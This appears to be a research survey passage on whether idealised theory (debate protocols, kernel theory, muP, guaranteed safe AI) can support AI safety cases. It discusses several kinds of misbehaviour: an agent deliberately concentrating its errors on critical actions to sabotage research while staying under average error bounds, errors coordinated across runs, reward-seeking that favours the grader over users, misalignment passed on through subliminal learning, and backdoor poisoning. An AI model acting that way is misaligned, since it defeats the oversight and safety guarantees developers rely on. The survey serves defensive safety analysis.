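Strategies are "close enough" for the proof only if neither player could gain more than ε/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ by changing strategy. With ε = 1%, *ρ* = 4 and five rounds, this limit is about 0.0000024, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1. A flat-looking reward curve is weak evidence that the strategies meet it.

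Only the completeness half assumes stability, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs it for usefulness but not for safety. An honest prover that can find only fragile arguments may lose, but a dishonest one still cannot gain from its dishonesty. However, when honesty isn't rewarded, training doesn't favor it, and the prover may learn to say anything. Its average reward will then fall below a known threshold, and safety depends on the developer noticing this and refusing to use the model. The original version also suggested making fragile arguments stable by voting over many pieces of independent evidence. Safety would then depend on the evidence being independent, which the protocol cannot check.

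The soundness half also guarantees less than it seems to. It proves that a good estimator exists by describing an algorithm that would construct one, but the algorithm needs the correct answers, which can take exponential time to compute. The proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training would find the same estimator. The estimator's size in the proof grows as 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. This is a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims, so each claim must split into only a few parts.

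### The error in the first version

The main theorem in the first version, from June 2025, was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. The definition used conditional probabilities and covered only estimates that stayed close to the truth for each subclaim regardless of the answers to the earlier ones, so it left out errors that occur together.

Suppose a conclusion holds if a majority of 99 subclaims are true, and all of them are in fact true. If the estimator gives each subclaim an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that 50 or more are false is less than one in 10⁷⁰. But the estimator could instead assign a 1% chance to all 99 being false together. Each subclaim would still have a probability of 99%, but the conclusion would have a 1% chance of failing. The old definition called such an argument extremely stable because it left out the second kind of estimate.

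Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen found the mistake, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected it in July 2026. The new definition limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability, so it covers linked errors too. This changes the theorem's guarantee, because the original assumed that *ρ* could be 1/2, which would make errors shrink from one level of the argument to the next. Under the new definition, *ρ* is at least 1 whenever the conclusion depends on the subclaims, and if *ρ* is above 1, the reward for honesty shrinks with each round.

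For about a year, a developer who cited the theorem in a safety case would have relied on a false statement. The problem was not easy to see. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, includes the question of whether this was the right notion of stability, but treats the theorem as proved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues thank Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, for rejecting one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions, but they do not report a complete machine-checked proof.

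This example shows that expert authors and a year of public scrutiny are not enough for a theorem that other claims depend on, though it can't show how often such proofs fail. A safety case should list "the proof is wrong" as a defeater for any recent theorem that no proof checker has verified. Here the general argument still held but the numbers changed, so a safety case would have needed new calculations but not a new structure.

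The three who found the error then worked with Brown-Cohen on a better protocol. In the version in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the first debater breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater can win immediately by showing that the argument is too fragile. If it doesn't, it picks a subclaim at random, with odds based on how much each one matters to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

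Suppose the first debater falsely says that two-thirds of a set of papers support a claim, when a majority do not. At least a quarter of the papers it cited must then be wrong or irrelevant, so picking one at random has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If that chance is at least 1/*ρ* in each round, the chance of catching a false answer over *d* rounds is at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. With *ρ* = 4 and five rounds, this is one in 1,024, and 5,000 debates would catch the error more than 99% of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims, an exhaustive debate would need about 9.5 billion human judgments.

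The new guarantee holds for each question separately, not only on average as the older one did. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgments as a black box can work with substantially fewer than *ρ*ᵈ of them. The limit on fragile arguments therefore applies to every such protocol. Debate of this kind doesn't make a long mathematical proof easier to check, because every step has to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for such claims and debate the rest.

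### Errors in the worst places

Even if a theorem is correct and its assumptions are realistic, a bound on the average error rate does not limit harm if a capable model can choose where its errors fall. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are critical, and its error rate is at most 0.1%, or 1,000 errors. If the errors fall at random, there is about a 10% chance that at least one critical action goes wrong. An agent that chooses its errors to cause harm could get all 100 critical actions wrong and still be 900 errors under the limit.

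UK AISI's agenda says that learning theory usually treats failures as random, while the worst case for safety is a model that "could strategically control the failures". *Learning Theory*, another UK AISI list of open problems, asks whether developers could restrict what a system can do when it errs.

Buhl and colleagues reply by restricting their safety case to low-stakes uses, where no small number of decisions can do much damage. They also keep training the agent during deployment. Debate evaluates every action, and the company retrains the agent after every *k* actions, so new kinds of error should not last long. If *h* is the most harm that one decision can do and *T* is the number of decisions, they suggest a limit on total harm that grows like this:

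*h·k·√T + h·ε′·T*

The first term covers errors that continued training corrects, and its average per decision shrinks over time. The second covers errors that remain at equilibrium, and its average does not shrink. With an ε′ of 0.1%, a million decisions could therefore include 1,000 that are each as harmful as possible. A use counts as low-stakes here only if the company can tolerate that much harm.

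This partly answers the objection because it drops the assumption that most errors are harmless. Buhl and colleagues treat every error as the worst possible one, and then argue that sabotage would take more errors than the agent can make in one run.

However, an average error rate does not determine how many errors the agent can make in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is limited to 0.1%, and sabotage takes ten errors. At that limit, the agent makes one error per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But if the agent can concentrate its errors, it could make ten in one run out of ten and none in the others, and still meet the same limit.

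Resetting the datacenter stops the agent from leaving itself notes, but every run starts with the same weights, so a cue in the question, such as a certain research topic, could be enough to trigger errors in the runs that matter. Buhl and colleagues list coordination between runs as a defeater. Continued training would help if debate exposed the errors, but they worry most about errors the judges can't catch, which training does not discourage and may even reward.

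A guarantee for each question would help more. If the company ran the protocol of Li and colleagues enough times on every answer, the agent could get a false answer through only on a question where the human judges were wrong. Saving the false answer for an important question would not be enough. The company could then concentrate on finding the judges' blind spots. But it would have to run many debates per answer, and the theorem assumes that human judgments are correct.

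Buhl and colleagues suggest handling higher stakes by debating many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. They also think that a proven error limit would in practice be good evidence that a model is not badly misaligned, and that judges may be less likely to miss severe errors than minor ones. They hope these ideas hold up but have not shown that they do. They accept that the low-stakes condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous systems, but argue that the case could still cover early systems that do safety research under careful controls.

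Even that use may not be low-stakes. A single false paper does little harm if other researchers repeat the work before relying on it, but one well-placed error could cause serious harm if the company uses the paper to decide how to train its next, more powerful model.

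## The view that idealised theory should guide work but not count as assurance

On the most skeptical view, an idealized theorem can suggest what to build, which experiments to run and which failures to look for, but any claim about a particular model's safety should rest on evidence about that model.

### Trust from prediction

Physicists derive the ideal gas law by assuming infinitely many particles. No real gas has infinitely many, but engineers use the law because it matches measurements, and they know it fails at high pressure. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, use the same example and expect a theory of neural networks to develop similarly. The research they find most promising prioritizes accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. Earlier theorists proved guarantees for simple learning systems, but deep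 networks train and generalize better than those guarantees can explain.

Among other things, Simon and colleagues want a theory to have clearly stated limits and claims that simple, repeatable measurements can check. They expect their own kind of theory to fail in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". Such failures are tolerable in science but more of a problem for a safety case, because a training set that an attacker has poisoned is also handcrafted. They don't rule out using theory to support assurance, though, and one of their goals for a mature theory is a rigorous foundation for AI safety work.

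Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position* that experiments on real models can't refute much of today's theory, because theorems about idealized limits rarely specify what experimenters should look for. The paper proposes attaching a "signature" to each theoretical idea, meaning a measurable pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right, along with the conditions under which the pattern should fade.

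### A theory that predicts learning rates

Maximal update parametrization (muP) is a set of rules for adjusting a network's initial weights and learning rates as the network gets wider. The learning rate controls the size of each training step, and a bad choice can ruin a run. Developers can't afford to train a frontier model many times to find the best value, so they would like to find it on a small model. With the usual setup, however, the best learning rate changes with width.

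The rules come from asking how much one training step changes the input to a single neuron. Suppose the neuron receives signals from *n* neurons in the layer before. At the start, the *n* weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel and the total grows only as √*n*. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up instead. Adam, a common training algorithm, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate *η*. If a typical signal has size *x*, then:

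*change in the neuron's input per step ≈ n × η × x*

To keep this change the same at every width, *η* has to shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. A developer who goes from a width of 256 to 8,192 should therefore divide the hidden layers' learning rate by 32.

Another rule sets how the final layer's weights shrink as the network's width *n* grows. Under the older scaling they shrink as 1/√*n*, and an infinitely wide network is in the kernel regime, where its internal representations barely change during training. Under muP they shrink as 1/*n*. As Simon and colleagues explain, the rest of the network then has to change more to compensate, so it learns features even at infinite width. The infinite-width limit is still an idealization, but under muP it includes the feature learning that the kernel regime leaves out.

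If these rules work, networks of different widths that follow them should have the same best learning rate. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Tensor Programs V* by tuning a model with 40 million parameters and using its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the larger model's training.

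Later tests were more mixed. Lingle (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploration of μ-Transfer*, trained models with up to 10 billion parameters and found that the learning rate carried over in most of the important cases. It did not carry over reliably when the normalization layers, which keep signals at a steady size, had trainable scale factors. Bjorck and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, found that longer training runs need smaller learning rates, which a theory about width alone doesn't predict.

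Other researchers tested the assumption behind the equation above, that weight changes and incoming signals line up. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett and colleagues (2024) trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters. They found that earlier assumptions about alignment would often have ruled out the best way to scale the learning rate. With suitable adjustments, other parametrizations also allowed transfer, and a new learning-rate rule for the standard parametrization outperformed muP. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice*, Kosson and colleagues (2025) reported that muP's alignment assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language model training. For the rest of training, they found, learning rates carry over mainly because of weight decay, the routine shrinking of weights.

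A prediction can succeed even if the explanation behind it is partly wrong. A developer who trusted muP's explanation and turned off weight decay might find that the learning rate no longer carried over to larger models. Successful predictions justify using a rule under conditions like those tested, but a safety case often needs a claim about untested conditions.

Researchers could find these problems because they can easily test learning rates by training models of many sizes and comparing the results. Nobody can test a theory of rare catastrophes this way, so a theory that has proved reliable on common events may be untested on the ones that matter most for safety. This is a reason not to use average-case theory as assurance, but it is also why supporters of guarantees want worst-case bounds.

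### Proofs about an incomplete world

A bad learning rate usually shows up in the training curve, and the developer can try again. But a false assumption in a safety proof may go unnoticed until an accident, and the proof can make people less inclined to look for it. Guaranteed safe AI is an approach that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Andrew Dickson, who published a critique of it in 2024, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool and gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, think its supporters promise more than safety proofs can deliver. Nora Ammann, who later took over ARIA's programme, answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

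Dickson mainly objects that a proof covers a simplified description of the world. Engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they proved only that the program would run as designed, not anything about the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because the developer then has to convince people that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time on threat modeling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

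Ammann replies that a world model has to be correct but doesn't have to be exact. Suppose the model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That prediction is true whether the real temperature is 31 or 47, and a proof that covers every temperature below 50 holds in both cases. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and usually much that can't. Ammann also relies on a monitor and a backup system in case the model is wrong.

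This answers the claim that only a perfect model would do. But somebody still has to justify the limit of 50 degrees, and a model that allows for too much is useless. If it allows for people doing anything at all, for instance, almost no action will be provably safe. In the comments on Ammann's post, a critic who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted the original proposal called the claim that sound overapproximations could be both feasible and informative "risible". The same critic thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks one of its conditions.

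The other objection concerns missing data. Dickson argues that a proof about the physical world needs detailed measurements of its starting state as well as a model. Predicting what a new virus would do to a person, for example, would require knowing an enormous amount about that person's body. Hatfield-Dodds says some of the science is missing too. An earlier proposal for provably safe systems included machines that make DNA, and Hatfield-Dodds took it to require a proof that each sequence is harmless to people. But biologists don't yet know what much of human genetic material does.

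In reply, Ammann proposes a cruder test. Scientists would model how each protein encoded by the virus's genes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. This test needs far less data than simulating a body, but it requires a complete list of surface proteins, and it would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. It also covers only infection, while a DNA sequence could encode a toxin.

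Steve Omohundro, who helped write the proposal, says in a comment on Ammann's post that a biosafety board was always meant to list the DNA sequences it considers safe, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make any others. This version is the easiest to defend because the proof has to establish so little, although a safety case would still need evidence that the board's list is right.

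Dickson also expects any guarantees to last only for short periods. Ammann thinks short guarantees could be enough if a simple backup controller is available. Before each step, a verifier would check that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next two steps, and the backup would take over if the check failed. The idea suits a power grid better than a system that publishes text or sends instructions to people, since a backup controller can't make people forget what they have read.

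Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model has far too many parameters for verification tools, and that treating its rounded computer arithmetic as exact would make the conclusions irrelevant. Ammann mostly accepts this, and says that guaranteed safe AI was never meant to prove things about the weights of large models. Ammann also accepts that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It suits well-understood domains such as electricity grids and supply chains.

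The critic in the comments was frustrated that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but about the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when asked why they matter. The complaint is fair for general-purpose models. Ammann answers that many narrow guarantees, especially for software and infrastructure, would still make dangerous AI less harmful. That may be true, but guarantees about infrastructure such as the power grid support a safety case for the grid, not for a model that someone might use to attack it.

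### Theorems as warnings

The theorems discussed so far all give reasons to think a system is safe, but a theorem can also give a reason to think it is unsafe. A false warning may waste a few weeks of testing, but that is usually less harmful than a false assurance, which may lead a company to release a dangerous model.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the sequences. When asked for its favorite animal, the student chose the owl 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterward.

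A more worrying experiment used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. The teacher and student start with identical weights. The teacher then takes one small training step, Δ, which makes it better at some task, such as praising owls. On any input at all, its output now differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the output on that input. The student takes a small step δ to imitate the teacher's output. If it does this by reducing the squared difference, then for some positive number *α*:

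*δ = α JᵀJΔ, and so δ · Δ = α‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0*

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. Unless the two steps are at right angles, a small enough step by the student also improves its performance on the teacher's task, even if the input has nothing to do with owls.

The experiments broke most of these assumptions. The student took many steps, it saw sampled numbers instead of the teacher's full output, and in the owl experiment the teacher's preference came from a prompt rather than training. But the assumption that the teacher and student start from the same weights did matter, much as the theorem suggests. The preference generally didn't transfer between different base models. An exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights.

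On its own, the theorem would have been a weak warning about real models. It assumes small steps and exact imitation, which make transfer easier to prove, and thousands of larger steps on filtered text might have removed the effect. The experiments showed that the effect sometimes survives such training. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) later found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, are usually enough to suppress it.

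A warning from idealized theory carries over to the real system without further experiments only if the idealized system is at least as safe as the real one in the relevant respect. For example, Li and colleagues proved a minimum number of human judgments for black-box debate protocols. This minimum applies even if every judgment is correct, and real judges' mistakes can't reduce it.

An assurance, by contrast, carries over if the idealized system is at least as *dangerous* as the real one, and a sound overapproximation is an attempt to build such a system. Warnings often have an advantage over assurances in practice, though not in logic, because theorists tend to simplify by removing noise, human error and hostile users, and most of these simplifications make the idealized world safer. A failure that remains in such a world is therefore much more informative than the absence of failures.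 Subliminal learning is an exception because the simplifications made the failure more likely.

Warnings can also lead researchers to study problems that hardly occur in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) makes this point about several famous puzzles, including grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. Researchers have mostly seen grokking on small, artificial datasets, and attempts to find it in realistic settings have failed.

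Subliminal learning has held up in enough tests to affect how a developer should write a safety case. A developer might argue that some training data is safe because they filtered out everything harmful. If a teacher model wrote the data, and it started from the same weights as the student being trained, subliminal learning is a defeater for that step. The possibility that the filter missed something is enough, even if the theorem doesn't describe the training run exactly. The developer can respond by using a different base model to write the data or by testing the student for the teacher's traits.

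### A prediction about reward-seeking

Developers can also use theory to anticipate a trend and work out how to measure it. One current worry is that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking models, which pursue whatever the grader rewards over the intended task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, training on a wider variety of tasks favors strategies that work across all of them, such as reward-seeking.

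A calculation shows why variety in training tasks could matter. Suppose each round of training multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.02, and that reward-seeking starts out a million times less common than an ordinary habit that suits one task. After 1,000 rounds on a single task, both have grown by the same factor, so the habit is still a million times more common. If the developer spreads the 1,000 rounds over 100 tasks, the habit for each task grows for only ten rounds, a gain of 22%. Reward-seeking grows for all 1,000 rounds, by a factor of about 400 million, and ends up more than 300 times as common as each habit.

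This calculation assumes that reward-seeking works equally well on every task and carries over fully from one task to the others, and that the habits don't carry over. It also holds the total amount of training fixed, as Apollo Research's prediction does. If the developer gave every new task its own 1,000 rounds, the habits would grow much more. *Physics of RL*, a post about a separate toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start.

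Related work uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. For a fixed list of possible responses, its simplest form is:

*change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z)*

Here *z* measures the trait in a response, *w* is the factor by which training multiplies that response's probability, and Cov is their covariance. If 20% of a model's answers flatter the user and training makes each of those answers 1.2 times as likely, the share rises to 24%, and the covariance is 0.04. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any such training step. To predict anything, a researcher has to add an assumption about *w*, such as that it rises with reward.

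*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this on a small artificial policy before moving on to small language models. For the artificial policy, the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that happened to correlate with quality became more common although the reward ignored it, and a trait that correlated with poor quality became rarer. If no response showed a trait initially, the trait couldn't spread, even if it would have earned a high reward. So this kind of theory can predict which existing traits are likely to become more common, but not which new ones might appear.

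Apollo Research reports that its framework held up across different training pipelines and models. Evidence from other experiments on reward-seeking is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers from Apollo and OpenAI taught four versions of OpenAI's o3, from different stages of one training run, that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. The later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result and did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

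Neither result settles the prediction about variety, because both experiments compared earlier and later stages of training. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same amount of computing power on different numbers of tasks. If the copies trained on more tasks were no more inclined to please the grader, that would be evidence against the prediction. If they were more inclined to, developers would have reason to look harder for reward-seeking in broadly trained models, but they would still have to measure how often any particular model does it.

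## Whether kernel and infinite-width assumptions hold for frontier models

A theorem about very wide networks can add more to a safety case the more closely real models match its assumptions. Researchers can check the match in some detail because the theory specifies which quantity must stay nearly constant during training and how wide a network must be.

### How a constant kernel makes training predictable

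Suppose a network with weights *θ* produces the output *f(x)* for an input *x*. The gradient ∇*f(x)* lists how fast the output changes as each weight increases. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how far a training step on one input changes the output on another, is the dot product of the two inputs' gradients:

*K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)*

Suppose a developer trains the network on *m* inputs. Let *rᵢ* be the output on input *i* minus the correct answer, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared *rᵢ*.

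1. Training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the steps are infinitely small, which theorists call gradient flow, the weights change at the rate *dθ/dt = −Σⱼ rⱼ∇f(xⱼ)*.
2. By the chain rule, each error changes at the rate *drᵢ/dt = ∇f(xᵢ) · dθ/dt = −Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)rⱼ*. In matrix form, *dr/dt = −Kr*.
3. The total squared error therefore changes at the rate −2*rᵀKr*. This is at most −2*λ*‖*r*‖², where *λ* is the smallest eigenvalue of *K*.
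4. If *λ* stays above some positive number *c* throughout training, then *‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖r(0)‖² e^(−2ct)*, so the training error decays exponentially.

The smallest eigenvalue is the speed at which training corrects the pattern of errors that takes longest to remove. Suppose two similar inputs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.9 with each other. The eigenvalues are then 1.9 and 0.1, so training takes 19 times as long to remove opposite errors on the two inputs as to remove an error they share. Training must remove opposite errors if the two inputs need different answers.

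The first three steps hold for any network under gradient flow. Only the fourth requires *K* to stay close to its initial value, and *K* normally changes as the weights do. If *K* does stay close, the formula in step 2 also predicts outputs on inputs outside the training set, so a developer could calculate how the finished model would respond to any input without training it. That would be very useful in a safety case.

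Width helps because with more neurons, each one's weights need to change less to fit the data. The kernel is a sum of small contributions from all the neurons, so it barely changes if none of their weights change much.

### A theorem that a computer has checked

This argument has been standard since about 2019, but only on paper. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote out a version of it in Lean with AI assistance, and Lean checked every step. The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of *p* neurons. With probability at least 1 − *δ* over the random starting weights, gradient flow follows a single path, and along it:

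*‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² e^(−λ₀t/2)*

Here *y* is the list of correct answers and *λ₀* is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel averaged over all possible random neurons. The proof allows the actual kernel's smallest eigenvalue to be lower than this by half of *λ₀* because of random initialization, and by another quarter of *λ₀* because of changes during training. That leaves *λ₀*/4, and doubling it as in step 4 gives the exponent.

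The hardest part of the argument looks circular. The kernel stays stable only if the weights don't move far, and the weights stop moving only if the error shrinks, which requires a stable kernel. To avoid this circularity, Zhu considers the first moment the weights could leave the permitted region. Until then the kernel has been stable and the error has been shrinking, so the weights can't have moved far enough to leave it. The version submitted for review assumed this limit on movement, but the final version proves it.

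Most of the remaining assumptions are false of a large language model:

| Assumption in Zhu's theorem | Typical large language model |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Dozens of transformer layers |
| Smooth, bounded activation function, such as tanh | Usually smooth but unbounded |
| Frozen biases | Trained biases, or none |
| Neurons start in pairs that cancel, so the first output is zero | Ordinary random weights |
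| Squared loss | Cross-entropy, a loss based on predicted probabilities |
| Infinitely small training steps | Finite steps with an optimizer such as Adam |
| *λ₀* above zero | Fails if one input has two different correct answers |
| Width above an explicit threshold | Far below it |

The width threshold comes mainly from the need to keep the kernel stable. For tanh, with inputs and answers of size one, Zhu's formula works out to approximately:

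*p > 450,000 × m⁴ / λ₀⁴*

Zhu estimated *λ₀* for ten random sets of inputs and calculated the required width for the median and worst sets. With 16 training inputs, the network needs about 2.5 quadrillion neurons for the median set and 5.4 quadrillion for the worst. With 32 inputs, it needs 10 to 55 quadrillion. Each neuron in the 16-input example has nine trainable weights, so the smallest of these networks would use more than 20 quadrillion weights to learn 16 numbers.

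Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model whose dimensions are public, has about 53,000 neurons in each of its widest layers and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The theorem's smallest network is nearly 50 billion times as wide. Fine-tuning uses much less data, but even 10,000 examples would require about 4.5 × 10²¹ neurons if *λ₀* were 1. In Zhu's examples *λ₀* was below 0.1, which would require even more neurons.

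The proof is correct, but frontier models don't meet its conditions. The conclusion could still hold for narrower networks, because the theorem gives a width that is sufficient for exponential decay, not one that is necessary.

Zhu's work shows how much a required width can depend on the proof. One step of the proof shows that the random starting kernel is close to its average. For 32 inputs and a tolerance of 0.3, the standard estimate requires about 1.7 million neurons for this step. A sharper estimate of the variance, which mathematicians have known for years, reduces this to about 17,000 for the same networks. The smaller figure is numerical, and Zhu has not yet built it into the full theorem, where the stability condition would still determine the required width.

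For language pretraining, though, the theorem's conclusion is false at any width. Many documents begin with the same few words and continue differently. A network gives the same output for the same input, so it can't match every continuation, and the training error can't fall to zero. In the theorem, these repeated inputs make *λ₀* = 0.

A proof checker doesn't check whether a theorem's assumptions can hold. Zhu's code includes an older result on how closely a wide network follows its linear approximation. Lean accepted the proof, but Zhu calculates that one of the assumptions can't hold with a constant that stays fixed as the network gets wider. Zhu doesn't rely on this result and proved another that measures the distance between weights differently.

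Even a network that met every condition would be guaranteed only to fit its training data. A safety case depends on what the model does on other inputs, and the more promising theorems for this use the kernel to predict the trained model's outputs.

### A certificate against poisoned data

In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of the training data to make the trained model fail. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also controls an input at test time, so the model may behave normally until an input contains a hidden trigger. Testing is a weak defense because testers don't know which trigger to try. A certificate would prove that no permitted change to the data could alter a given prediction.

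Proving that a model is robust to data poisoning is hard because each change to the data leads to a different trained model, and nobody can train them all. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam et al., 2024) uses the kernel regime to avoid this problem. Its method, QPCert, has three stages.

1. **From a network to a support vector machine.** A support vector machine is an older kind of classifier. It compares a new input *x* with each training example and predicts a class, +1 or −1, from the sign of *Σᵢ yᵢαᵢK(x, xᵢ)*. Training only has to choose the weights *αᵢ*, each between 0 and a fixed limit. An infinitely wide network, trained with a suitable loss, makes exactly the same predictions as a support vector machine that uses the network's NTK.
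2. **From training to equations.** Choosing the *αᵢ* is a convex problem, so a set of equations and inequalities describes its best solutions exactly. Gosch and colleagues replace "train on the poisoned data" with these conditions. The attacker's choice and the training that follows then form a single optimization problem.
3. **From equations to a mixed-integer program.** The attacker can affect training only by changing the kernel. QPCert calculates the highest and lowest value that each kernel entry could take, and uses on-off variables for conditions of the form "one of these two numbers must be zero". What remains is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem for which good commercial solvers exist.

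The solver searches for the attack that pushes the prediction furthest toward the other class. If the prediction keeps its sign under that attack, QPCert certifies it. QPCert treats the kernel entries as if the attacker could set each one separately, which no real attacker could do. This overapproximation is sound, so QPCert won't certify a fragile prediction, though it may fail to certify a robust one.

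Gosch and colleagues tested QPCert on graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. One dataset consisted of research papers linked by citations, with 20 labeled papers for training and 1,215 to classify. Even when the attacker could slightly alter all 20 labeled papers, QPCert certified some of the predictions. Networks that used the citations had higher certified accuracy than one that ignored them. Gosch and colleagues also ran actual attacks and found that the certificates were close to the best possible for small changes and looser for large ones.

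*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) presents a companion method for attackers who change labels instead. Here the conversion loses nothing, so the result is the exact worst case. In tests on 50 papers from the same citation data, an average of 86% of a standard graph network's predictions survived the worst possible change to one of the 20 training labels. The figure was 56% with two changed labels and 47% with three.

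These figures assume that the attacker must choose one set of label changes for all 50 papers. With four labels changed, the method certifies more than 40% of predictions for several networks under this assumption, but none if the attacker can choose a new set for each paper. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a developer who trains a model once, because that developer faces a single set of changes.

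Both methods are far from frontier scale. The label method solves an optimization problem with three binary variables per training example, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. With 20 labeled papers, certifying the 50 predictions jointly took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days.

The assumption gap is also large, because all the reported certificates are for infinitely wide networks. The researchers calculated them from support vector machines and did not train finite networks to compare. For a network whose narrowest layer has *h* neurons, Gosch and colleagues state that, with high probability, its output differs from the support vector machine's by at most:

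*c × ln(h) / √h*

Whether the certificate carries over depends on the constant *c*. At a width of 16,384, ln(*h*)/√*h* is about 0.076. If *c* is 1 and the certified prediction is at least 0.3 away from changing sign, the certificate carries over. If *c* is 100, the difference could be as large as 7.6, and the certificate is worthless. Keeping the difference to 0.1 would then require a network about 390 million neurons wide.

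Nobody has worked out *c*. Sabanayagam and colleagues say that research on the NTK has mostly studied how errors shrink as width grows, without calculating the constants. In their appendix, they derive a bound that shrinks faster, as ln(*h*)/*h*, but it includes a factor of *R*³ᴸ⁺¹, where *L* is the number of layers and *R* limits how far the weights move. If *R* is 2, this factor is 16 for one layer and about 4 × 10⁹⁰ for 100 layers. The true difference may be much smaller, but this formula wouldn't give a developer a usable figure for a deep network.

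The error bound would also have to hold for every poisoned dataset the attacker could choose. Otherwise the attacker might pick one on which the finite network and the support vector machine disagree.

*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (Liu, Tai et al., 2025) compares networks of a realistic width, 10,000 neurons, trained on simulated data, with predictions calculated from the matching kernels. In theory the two should agree, but the networks' average prediction error was about 0.2, roughly three times that of most of the kernels. Adding a second hidden layer reduced the networks' error by 7% and made almost no difference to most of the kernels.

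The kernels predicted the data well, as expected, because one of them generated it. But the networks didn't match the kernels, contrary to the theory. One possible explanation is that the networks hadn't finished training, since the theory compares the kernel with a network trained forever. Liu and colleagues' experiment can't show which assumption failed, but it shows that 10,000 neurons and a small learning rate are not enough to safely assume that a network and its kernel are equivalent.

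### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The case against the kernel regime is strongest for pretraining. Without feature learning, fine-tuning a pretrained model with a new output layer would work about as well as fine-tuning an untrained one. In practice the pretrained model works better, which is why developers spend enormous sums on pretraining.

Measurements on smaller networks support this. *Deep Learning versus Kernel Learning* (Fort et al., 2020) tracked the kernel during the training of image classifiers. The kernel changed rapidly during the first few passes through the data, and the changed kernel performed far better than the original. After that it changed more steadily.

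St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, argue that the contrast between "lazy" training and feature learning is too simple. As networks get wider, the change in each neuron's activity shrinks toward zero, but there are more neurons, and in their experiments the total change did not vanish. They also prove that the activity of the last hidden layer doesn't stay constant. A developer therefore can't infer much from finding that the activity of individual neurons hardly changed. But their result doesn't show that frontier pretraining is in the kernel regime, because it concerns networks whose kernel stays constant even so.

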